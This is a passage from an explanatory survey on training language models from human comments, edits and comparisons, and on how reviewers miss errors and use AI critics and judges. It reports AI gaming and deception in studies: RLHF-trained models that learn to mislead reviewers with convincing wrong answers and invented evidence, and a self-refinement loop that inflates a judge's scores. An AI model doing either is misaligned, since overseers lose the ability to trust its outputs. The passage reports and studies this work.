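| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the revisions | 31.3% |

The revisions led the human-written summaries by 2.4 points, about one standard error of the difference if the two results are independent. The revisions also led with 100 and 1,000 examples, so luck is a less likely explanation. But with only 100 comments, the fine-tuned model did worse than the model that wrote the drafts.

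Scheurer and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model, which picked the best of 64 summaries for each post. This method beat all the fine-tuned models. Combining the reward model with the model fine-tuned on revisions gave a win rate of 50.8% in a separate evaluation, about level with the human summaries. However, generating 64 summaries takes far more computation each time someone uses the system, so we can't tell from this experiment whether 5,000 comments or 5,000 comparisons make better training data.

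A further test measured how much the comments improved the revisions:

| Revision | Preferred to the first draft | Fixes the comment's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Written with the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five written with the comment | 69.1% | 57.4% |

If a revision were no better than the draft, readers would prefer it about half the time. Asking the model to improve its summary without a comment raised that rate by 9.4 percentage points, and providing the comment added another 4.5. About two-thirds of the improvement before selection therefore needed no reviewer. An experiment on comments has to include revisions written without them, because otherwise the measured benefit of comments will include improvements the model can make alone.

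The method also became harder to use when the comments came from hired reviewers. In the 2022 report, the researchers wrote the comments themselves and often described what the summary should contain. Software then picked the revision most similar to the comment. The 2023 comments were more varied, and picking by similarity did no better than picking at random. The scoring in step 4 beat a random pick 56% of the time, while choosing the longest revision did so 65% of the time, so the preference for revisions may partly be a preference for length.

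### Learning from users' edits

People who use a writing assistant often edit its drafts before sending them. These edits cost the developer nothing, and the user has a reason to make them properly. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) used such edits to work out what a person wants without fine-tuning the model.

Their system, CIPHER, keeps written descriptions of the user's preferences, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier documents, combines their descriptions into one, and adds that to the prompt. If the user then makes more than minor edits, a language model writes a new description to explain them. If the user changes almost nothing, CIPHER keeps the description it just used, because a new one based on the lack of edits would wrongly describe the user as having no preferences.

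Users can read these descriptions and correct them, which they can't do with a model's parameters. Gao and colleagues also wanted to avoid the cost of fine-tuning a model for every user and the risk of undoing its safety testing. CIPHER's drafts of summaries and emails needed less editing than those from the other methods they tried.

But GPT-4 played the user, and it edited according to a short list of preferences, the kind of description CIPHER tries to recover. A real person might correct a date, soften a sentence and delete a paragraph in the same edit, and a single description of style couldn't explain all three. GPT-4 also changed something every time it was told to edit, even when the draft already fitted its preferences, so the researchers had it check first whether an edit was needed. Requiring human reviewers to edit every answer could encourage the same unnecessary changes.

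Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, used the same two tasks to compare imitating the edits with applying DPO to pairs of edit and original. Their analysis gives a reason why imitation can fall short. Let $d$ be the distance between the model's present distribution of answers and the ideal one, and let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability that the user edits an answer all the way to the ideal. Under their assumptions, the distance after one round of editing satisfies

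$$d_{\text{edited}} \le (1-\gamma)\,d.$$

If $d$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, the edited answers are at most 0.1 from the ideal. If $\gamma$ is only 0.1, they may still be 0.45 away. Imitation teaches the model to write like the edited answers, so more edits of the same kind don't remove the remaining distance to the ideal. DPO needs only the direction of the improvement, but it depends on pairs that cover the answers the trained model might give.

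To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on edits by a simulated user who either applied every preference or only some of them. They then measured how much a thorough simulated user still had to change, relative to the length of the draft:

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
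| Imitating the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on edit and original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As predicted, imitation lost most of its benefit on summaries when the edits were partial. DPO did better than imitation in both tests with partial edits, but with thorough edits it made the summaries worse than no training. Combining the losses worked very well for summaries but did not improve emails with partial edits. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves, and the researchers cut off the repetition before measuring.

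### HelpSteer3 and its separate editors

The largest public collection of human comments and edits comes from Nvidia. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, describe how more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries commented on answers or edited them. The two jobs went to separate groups:

1. Three to five reviewers comment on an answer in 2 to 10 sentences, starting with whether it is not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. They can compare their comments on two answers before submitting, so that they don't judge small flaws too harshly.
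2. The team keeps the three comments whose verdicts are closest.
3. It leaves out answers that most reviewers called perfectly helpful, because they need no editing, and answers that most called not helpful, because they need writing from scratch.
4. An editor revises the answer to address the comments and writes a summary of the changes.
5. A language model checks which comments the summary addresses, and the team drops the others from the training example.

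The finished data contain comments on 81,642 answers and edits to 14,461. Without the final check, the editing model could learn from careless examples that it can ignore comments. But the check relies on the editor's summary, so an editor who described a change without making it could pass.

Many early edits ignored the comments and followed the editor's own opinion. The team had these tasks redone, so each of these answers had both a bad and a good edit. Bad edits shortened the answers by an average of 122 characters, while good edits lengthened them by 33. The originals averaged about 1,700 characters, and the changes in length varied so much that an auditor couldn't identify a bad edit from its length alone.

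When an editor disagreed with a comment, the commenter was right much more often in the cases the researchers inspected. Editors had a reason to overlook problems that would take a long time to fix, while commenters didn't have to fix what they reported. Deleting a passage is also quicker than writing a new one, which probably explains the shorter answers. Separating the jobs therefore made commenters more honest about large problems, but someone still had to check that the editors acted on the comments.

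A "bad" edit wasn't always worse for the user. In one answer about destination weddings, a reviewer found a point on "unique experiences" too generic. The good edit removed only that point. The bad edit also cut a point about the local economy and added that couples can marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad. A couple might find that advice useful, but the team counted the edit as bad because nobody had asked for the extra changes. Training on such pairs therefore teaches a model to follow comments rather than to write the best possible answer.

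### Why the editing model copied

Wang and colleagues first trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the human edits. Unlike the human editors, the resulting model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults.

The researchers suspect that the model learned to copy the original text as a shortcut to lowering the supervised loss, which adds up errors token by token. Editors keep most of the original text. If 380 of the 400 tokens in an edited answer come from the original, a model can predict most of the answer by copying.

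The way a model chooses its words can make this worse, because even a model that predicts edits fairly well may never make one. As an invented example, suppose an answer has ten places where an editor might begin a change, and the model gives a change at each place a 20% probability, for an average of two changes. The team had the model choose the most likely token at every step. In each of these places that would be the original token, so the model would copy the whole answer. If it instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it would leave the answer unchanged only $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of the time.

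To stop the editing model from returning answers unchanged, the team trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either a bad edit or the unchanged answer. The editing model then wrote four edits for each task, and training compared each edit's score with the average of the other three. If three real edits score 1.0 and a copy scores −0.5, the copy is 1.5 below the average of the other three, while each real edit is 0.5 above its own comparison average, so training makes the copy less likely and the real edits more likely. After this stage, the model no longer returned plain copies.

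The pairs didn't include any answers that were better left alone, so this stage could teach the model to avoid copying an answer that needs work, but couldn't teach it to recognise when an answer is already good enough.

### Results with and without comments

Nvidia also trained a model to write comments like the human ones. In the complete system, one model drafts an answer, the comment model criticises it, and the editing model revises it using up to three comments. The team tested this on three benchmarks, with GPT-4 models as judges. AlpacaEval has mostly easy prompts, MT Bench has harder ones, and Arena Hard has the most difficult:

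| System | AlpacaEval | MT Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Editing without comments, imitation only | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Editing with comments, imitation only | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |
| Editing with comments, after preference training | 62.8 | 9.16 | 87.0 |

Comparing the two imitation-only rows is the fairest test of the comments. With comments, the score was 1.9 points higher on Arena Hard and 3.0 points lower on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues conclude that only hard tasks need specific criticism. That is plausible, but each Arena Hard score has an uncertainty of about ±1.5 points, so the evidence is weak. Preference training added only 0.6 points on Arena Hard, although it had stopped the model from copying almost a third of the answers.

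The system helped a weaker starting model much more, raising the Arena Hard score of Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. The size of the comment and editing models also mattered, since versions with 8 billion parameters lowered five of the six scores when tested on two starting models.

For a small human test, the team used a version of the system that uses more compute to write several drafts and many comments and pick the best result. Three of Nvidia's own annotators compared its answer with the plain draft for each of 50 prompts. The team set aside six prompts because at least one annotator marked both answers as invalid. Of the other 44, the system's answer was better on 16, about the same on 21 and worse on 7. Most of the improvements were slight, and if the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would still happen about 9% of the time.

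These experiments mainly test editing while a model is in use, rather than fine-tuning the answering model on human edits. In the closest test of such fine-tuning, the team fine-tuned models on the system's finished answers to about 22,000 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 88.8. But a stronger Nvidia model, which scored 85.0 without any editing, had written the drafts, so Llama could have gained a lot by imitating them. When the team fine-tuned the Nvidia model on the same answers, its score rose to 88.4. Even this smaller gain combines the effects of commenting, editing and choosing the best of several answers.

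### Rewrites and plain preferences at equal cost

No published experiment appears to have spent the same amount on human rewrites and on plain comparisons, then trained a model on each. Several experiments cover part of this question, including the work on highlighted passages and simulated users and two studies that used corrections by human translators. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on corrected machine translations, and *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve a new model with corrections of older systems' output.

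| Experiment | Who wrote the rewrites | Imitation tested | Rewrite-over-original pairs tested | Plain preferences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (2024) | People | Yes | Yes | No |
| Highlighted passages (2025) | A model, guided by people | Yes | Only after imitation | Yes |
| Simulated users (2026) | A model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Older translations (2026) | People | Yes | Yes | No |

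The experiment with highlighted passages comes closest. Reviewers took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked passages and gave reasons. That is only 9% longer, probably because they spent most of the time reading two long answers about a source document. Llama 3.1 8B then revised each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained one model on 277 ordinary preference pairs and another on 277 pairs that each matched a full rewrite with its original. In human comparisons, the model trained on rewrites scored 147 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 70% of the time. A third model, trained on every intermediate revision as well (1,303 pairs), scored another 22 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Its lead over the model trained on ordinary preferences could be anywhere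 from 4 to 247 points. A model judge, which made many more comparisons, also clearly favoured the third model.

Training on the rewrite pairs started from a model that had already learned to imitate the finished rewrites, while training on the plain pairs started from the original Llama. Imitation alone had not improved Llama's score, so the different starting points probably don't explain the whole difference in results. A more serious problem is that nobody tested revisions Llama made without human highlights. GPT-3 could improve its summaries considerably without a comment, so some of the benefit here may have come from Llama's own revising.

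The translation experiments used real human rewrites. Berger and colleagues argue that a correction shows a preference more reliably than a choice between two finished texts, because the editor is trying to improve the text. They compared imitation with training on pairs of original and corrected texts, and also tested combinations of the two. Their loss for pairs is lowest when the gap between the two texts' log-probability ratios equals a fixed value, so training stops widening the gap once it reaches that value.

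Imitation followed by a combined loss gave the best or nearly the best results on automatic measures of quality. For English to German, it scored 95.91 on one measure, compared with 95.63 for imitation alone and 95.87 for training on pairs alone. For English to Russian, the scores were 95.85, 95.29 and 89.65, in the same order. Training on pairs alone did badly in Russian partly because the starting model often translated its instructions instead of the text. Making a correction more likely than a faulty translation doesn't help much if the model is unlikely to write either.

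The Russian data also contained fewer useful examples for training on pairs than for imitation, because translators had left 5,263 of the 9,290 translations unchanged. Each unchanged translation is a useful example for imitation, but as a pair it consists of two identical texts, from which a model can learn nothing. A workflow that saves only the edited answers would lose the evidence that these originals were acceptable.

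Rewrites can also become outdated. An editor usually keeps most of the original wording, so a correction of an old system's translation may be worse overall than what a new model writes by itself. Dhaipule and colleagues at Amazon had this problem when they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on such corrections. For English-to-Hindi translation, imitation raised the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4 points.

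Their solution was to learn from the difference between the old translation and its correction without imitating either. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w-r_l) + \lambda \max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure how much more likely the correction and the old translation have become since training began, and $y_b$ is the new model's own translation. The first term discourages the model from copying the correction, and the second keeps the model favoring the correction over the old translation. The last term applies only if the model becomes less likely to write its own translation. The full version also limits how much the model's predictions can change at each token.

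With this loss, the share of Hindi segments that passed every check rose by 14.9 points according to model judges, and by 13.8 points when professional translators checked a sample. The researchers had selected the Hindi corrections to teach style and fluency, and the gains were mostly in those areas. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points according to the model judges and 3.5 according to the translators. For Turkish, where the corrections were not selected, the overall gain was 4.6 points. A team that stores rewrites should therefore also record which model wrote the original, and compare old rewrites with the current model's answers before training on them.

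To compare the methods using equal amounts of reviewer time, researchers would first time the work. If a comparison took two minutes and a rewrite took eight, 200 hours would yield 6,000 comparisons or 1,500 rewrites. The researchers could then train copies of the same model on the comparisons, on the rewrites as examples, on pairs of rewrite and original, and on the examples and pairs together. Another copy, trained on revisions the model made without human help, would show how much of the improvement depended on reviewers.

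## Experiments on what reviewers miss and on giving them AI help

Comparisons, comments and rewrites all depend on a reviewer noticing errors in an answer. If the reviewer misses one, the faulty answer may enter training as the better of a pair or as an example to imitate. Researchers have measured how often people approve wrong answers, and whether a language model that points out possible errors lowers that rate or adds mistakes of its own.

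### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers checked the answers for particular errors and had instructions to look up facts online. Another group rated overall quality. The authors checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates:

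| Tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Prompt misrepresented, crowdworkers | Prompt misrepresented, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers, where the authors found the most. The authors checked 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 each, so their error rate for any one style could easily be off by ten percentage points. They may also have been stricter than the crowdworkers, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap between the two groups' error rates was about 22 points for authoritative answers and only 5 for unsure ones. Complex language didn't make the crowdworkers miss more factual errors, though it did make them less likely to notice repetition.

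A second test showed that a flaw in one aspect of an answer can lower its ratings on others. The researchers sometimes paired an answer with one the same model had written for a different prompt. People correctly marked the misplaced answer as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though the truth of a statement doesn't depend on the question. On a form with separate boxes for accuracy, relevance and style, people may therefore record the same overall opinion in each box.

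The quality ratings rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, so a reward model trained on them could learn to score confident answers higher whether or not they are right. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. The two models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF caused the difference in assertiveness.

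Factual errors also lowered the overall ratings much less than refusals did. People who first went through the list of errors gave overall ratings that matched those errors more closely, which supports RedNote's practice of checking for faults before ranking answers.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

If reviewers miss certain errors, training on their judgements could teach a model to make those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

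The researchers first trained models of 7 billion parameters to imitate good examples, then continued with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers.

They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot, reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The programming result therefore comes from training with a reward that imitates a quick human check, rather than one learned from preferences.

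The researchers then hired 35 people through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. None of the reviewers knew whether an answer came from before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
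|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. The share of wrong answers that reviewers approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 percentage points for programming, a relative increase of about 60% in both tasks. The abstract gives the percentage-point figures as percentages. The researchers compared only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

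In the reading task, the trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In the programming task, its wrong programs often passed all three to five of a reviewer's tests, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet the reviewer accepted only the trained model's program. The trained model's programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied more on tests than on reading the code.

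Reviewers were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. In another comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came from the flawed rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself.

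### Whether the reviewers had enough time

Reviewers in the reading experiment had three minutes, which was too little time to read a whole passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Even before reinforcement learning, reviewers were wrong on more than 40% of choices between two answers, when guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The experiment therefore measures how people judge an argument when they can check only a little of the evidence.

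Many paid reviewers work in similar conditions, like the Outlier worker who described having five minutes for an essay-length text. The objection is more serious for projects that give experts most of an hour. The students knew Python but weren't professional developers, and Wen and colleagues didn't compare reviewers of different ability. To separate the effects of time and skill, researchers could give the same answers to students and professionals, with some in each group having ten minutes and others no limit. If the rise in false approvals disappeared without a limit, paying reviewers for more time could solve the problem, but if it remained, they would need better tools or other evidence.

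The experiment also needs repeating with current models. A stronger model would get fewer of these questions wrong, but people might find its remaining errors harder to spot. Researchers should measure every stage of training, because the results may differ by behaviour. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found in 2026 that most of the sycophancy in three open models was present before preference training, whereas in the 2024 experiment false approvals rose during reinforcement learning.

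### OpenAI's critique models

One way to help reviewers is to show them a model's criticisms of the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at OpenAI in which labelers looked for faults in summaries of one aspect of a text, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight model-written criticisms and could adopt any of them with a click.

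For some of the summaries, another labeler had deliberately written a misleading version with a subtle fault. People working alone found the fault 27% of the time, and people with the model's criticisms found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The labelers who had planted the faults also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 73% of the criticisms from people working alone and 71% of those from people with AI help. People with help made more criticisms, both valid and invalid. The average number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which means that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. An editor revising the summary would therefore also have more invalid criticisms to ignore.

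AI help also lowered the ratings. For summaries written by the model, people working alone found a fault in 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while people with help found a fault in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. If a project introduces AI help halfway through, its later ratings will be lower even if the answers haven't changed. The project should record which ratings came from people with help and avoid comparing them directly with ratings from people without it.

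Two years later, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the method:

1. A contractor takes a program written by ChatGPT and inserts a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code, and checks that an existing critic model misses it in at least one of three attempts.
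3. The contractor compares several criticisms of the altered program, rating whether each one mentions the bug and whether it includes trivial or invented problems.
4. The researchers train a reward model on these ratings and use it to train CriticGPT.

Inserting a bug gives contractors a known fault to judge the criticisms against. Contractors agreed with each other less often when they compared criticisms of unaltered programs, and a critic trained only on those comparisons did much worse. Because inserted bugs are not typical of a model's own mistakes, the team also tested CriticGPT on bugs that reviewers had found during ordinary ChatGPT training. On these bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

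CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience. They spent a median of 50 minutes on each program, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the difference. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that the contractors made fewer comments, and the second was that they lacked knowledge of particular software libraries.

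CriticGPT reported more trivial and invented bugs than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's criticism found more problems than people working alone, but no more than CriticGPT did by itself, and they reported fewer false ones than CriticGPT. They mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and seldom added new ones, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

A developer can choose how many false alarms to accept. The software generates 28 candidate criticisms and selects the one with the highest value of

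$$r(c) + \lambda\, n(c),$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score for criticism $c$, $n(c)$ is the number of passages that it criticises, and $\lambda$ sets the value of an extra comment. Suppose one candidate has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. The short one wins if $\lambda$ is below 0.2 and the long one wins if it is above. Longer criticisms catch more real bugs and include more invented ones. The team didn't know which balance produces the best training data, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

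### Rechecking answers that reviewers called flawless

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who checked "flawless" answers without a criticism gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

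The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% applies to flawless-rated answers in general, so these figures don't show that the criticisms made people four times as likely to find a problem. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, people confirmed problems in 6% of all the answers, no more than second reviewers found unaided. If it flagged nearly all of them, its criticisms revealed many more problems. Either way, the flags could save work by showing people where to look. Answers whose criticisms the reward model scored highly were more likely to contain a real problem, so a project with time to recheck only a few answers could start with those.

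Some people may also have lowered a rating because the criticism sounded convincing. Researchers could measure this by giving second reviewers the same flagged answers, showing the criticism to only half of them, and having an expert settle the differences. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics may introduce consistent new biases into the labels. They found better criticisms but didn't test whether training on the improved labels produces a better model.

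### Suggestions that come before the judgement

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a suggestion they see before making up their own minds. A model's suggestions can raise the average quality of labels while making reviewers less likely to catch that model's errors.

Suppose a reviewer working alone picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, a model does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the reviewer sees the model's choice first, accepts it without thinking half the time, and judges independently the other half, the reviewer's accuracy rises to 85%. But on comparisons the model gets wrong, the reviewer's accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. Two such reviewers would agree 79% of the time instead of 68%, although neither has become better at judging. A majority vote of three would be right 91% of the time with the model's suggestions and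 90% without them, so the suggestions add little once several people vote.

Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, tested three kinds of AI help with professional reviewers at Meta. The first was pre-annotation, in which a model fills in answers before the person starts. Two groups of 23 people classified the same 1,187 comments on social media posts, for example as relevant, funny or supportive. One group saw a model's confidence in each label, with the likely labels already selected.

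Pre-annotation saved an average of 3.2 seconds per comment, or 12%, and accuracy rose from 96.3% to 96.5%. Accuracy was high in both groups because most comments lacked most of the characteristics. Results varied for rarer labels. With help, people found 67% of the comments that asked a meaningful question, up from 46%. But only 40% of the comments they marked as informative or insightful really were, down from 62.5%.

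People took longer when their answers differed from the model's. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that professionals examine the suggestions critically. It could also mean that the disputed comments were harder, or that changing an answer takes more clicks than leaving it. A better measure of anchoring would use only the labels the model got wrong and compare how often each group made the same mistake. The team had the data for this, since both groups labelled the same comments and auditors had decided the right answers.

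### When people rewrite a model's draft

In the second study, people wrote answers to 714 questions about images. Ten people worked alone, and another ten could see a draft from an early version of Llama 3, which they were told to use as a starting point and not copy. Auditors then compared the answers without knowing which group had written them.

The people with drafts wrote answers that were 39% longer and took 23% more time, partly because they had to read and check several paragraphs. Their answers were more helpful in 26.0% of comparisons and less helpful in 22.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. For honesty, which here meant factual accuracy, the overall results were almost equal, but some types of question differed sharply:

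| Type of question | More accurate with the draft | More accurate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in an image | 31.1% | 13.3% |
| Recognising objects | 6.5% | 30.4% |
| Understanding a scene | 13.3% | 46.7% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Each type had only about 45 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that people had included the model's invented details in their own answers, despite the instruction not to copy. This is especially harmful in supervised fine-tuning because the new model would learn the earlier model's mistakes from examples that appear to be human-written. An auditor who believes people wrote them may also check them less carefully.

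The reviewers said the drafts made the work less tiring and were particularly useful for identifying things like plants and landmarks. Yet drafts made answers less accurate on some tasks, including recognising objects. A project therefore can't rely on reviewers' satisfaction to decide where to offer drafts. It could test each type of question first and offer drafts only where they improve accuracy. Based on Meta's results, a project would offer drafts for reading text in images but not for describing scenes, though the right tasks might be different with a newer model.

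The third study tested a model as an auditor. Llama 3 70B graded 397 human answers as "Good", "Minimum" or "Insufficient" on four criteria. Seventeen researchers reviewed the model's grades and supplied their own where they disagreed. The model's and researchers' grades matched on all four criteria for 79.6% of answers.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers saw the model's grades before deciding. Nearly all the answers were also good, so chance agreement was high. For comprehensiveness, the model graded about 90% of answers "Good", and random grades in the same proportions would have matched its grades about 81% of the time. The observed agreement was 83%, though the chance level was a little below 81% because the researchers gave somewhat fewer "Good" grades than the model. A useful test of a model auditor would include many bad answers and have people grade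 all the answers before seeing the model's grades.

### Judging first and seeing the AI analysis afterwards

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, tried to get the benefit of AI help without the anchoring. They collected judgements about AI agents that send messages or publish posts on a person's behalf and may reveal private information while doing so. Their dataset has 1,350 pairs of such actions and 3,516 sets of labels from 599 people. Each person works through the following steps:

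1. Read the situation, the user's instruction and the two possible actions.
2. Mark whether each action leaks sensitive information or leaves out something the task needs, choose the better one, and explain the choice in writing.
3. Submit these answers. Only then does the software show an AI-written list of the information in each action, with a note of anything that appears in only one.
4. Revise the labels, the choice or the explanation if the list reveals something the person overlooked.

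Suppose an agent emails a manager to request a day off for an employee, and one version of the email mentions the employee's medical test. A reviewer who skimmed the email may not notice the test until step 4. The reviewer still has to judge whether mentioning it was wrong, because the list doesn't include that judgement.

This order works only if people take the first answer seriously. Someone who knows that a list is coming may guess in step 2 and review carefully only after seeing it. A project that saves both versions can check for people who revise far more often than others. It could also use the saved versions to measure how much the list influences people, and have an expert check whether the revisions were improvements. In the Meta studies, people saw the suggestion first, so there was no earlier judgement to compare.

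Even a neutral list of the differences between two actions can steer reviewers' attention. Reviewers saw the actions but not the emails, calendars and other data the agent had used, so they mostly judged whether something was missing by comparing the two. The list makes that comparison easier, but it can't reveal a fact that both actions left out. Reviewers agreed on missing information 75.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12, partly because they marked just 16.5% of actions as incomplete. They agreed on leaks 78.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56. These figures may be higher than they would have been for the first answers, because everyone could revise after seeing the same list.

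A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, scores how specific each written explanation is and flags poor ones. "A is better" would be a poor explanation, while "B tells the manager about a medical test that isn't needed to request leave" names the information, the recipient and the reason. If a person has many flags, the researchers read that person's work and remove all of it if they confirm the problem.

The model can check whether an explanation is specific much more easily than whether it is true. A reviewer might give a detailed reason based on a misreading, or paste in a fluent one from a chatbot, as some contractors do despite a ban. The human check protects people with an unusual writing style from automatic removal, but a person may never read a false explanation that the model found specific. Auditors would also need to read a random sample of unflagged explanations.

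### Sending easy cases to AI judges and hard ones to people

Giving a person AI help with every answer doesn't reduce the number of answers they have to read. An AI judge can instead decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people, a strategy that Wang and colleagues describe from earlier research.

Suppose a project has 10,000 comparisons. The judge labels 8,000 with high confidence and gets 95% of those right. People label the other 2,000 and get 85% right. Together they produce 9,300 correct labels with a fifth of the human work. However, 400 of the 700 errors are among the judge's high-confidence labels, which no person would see. If people also checked a random 400 of those labels, the sample would contain about 20 errors. They could then estimate the judge's error rate to within about two percentage points, and perhaps notice a pattern, such as a preference for confident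 wording.

PrivacyAlign shows what can go wrong without such a sample. People saw a pair of actions only if three models agreed that at least one of the actions leaked sensitive information. This saved people from reading harmless pairs, but it also excluded a pair if even one model missed its only leak. People's labels on the remaining pairs are therefore little help in estimating how often the models miss leaks.

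The judge's confidence also has to track whether its judgments are correct. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that models could sometimes tell that an answer was flawed but couldn't explain the flaw. A project could therefore route answers by a model's estimate of whether they contain a fault, even if its written criticisms are poor. But difficulty for a model isn't the same as difficulty for a person. The people in the 2024 reading experiment did little better than guessing, so sending them the hard cases with three minutes each would have added more noise than information. Hard cases need reviewers with enough time and the right knowledge.

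A judge that is accurate at first can become less reliable when a model optimizes its writing for the judge's scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised college application essays five times, and a second copy of GPT-3.5 scored each version and gave advice. Separately, 23 people with a background in the humanities graded the essays, with three people per essay.

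The judge model's scores rose and stayed high, while people's scores fell for the last versions of the essays. Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay alone, gave scores close to people's. The judge's scores became inflated when it and the writer saw the same number of earlier drafts and comments. When they saw different numbers, the gap between the judge's scores and people's was no longer statistically significant. The problem was milder with GPT-4. The experiment didn't involve fine-tuning, but the result suggests two precautions for training. The judge shouldn't see the history of drafts, and people should regularly grade answers from the latest model, because a judge that was accurate on older models' answers may not be accurate on new ones.

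### A task on which AI judges still trail experts

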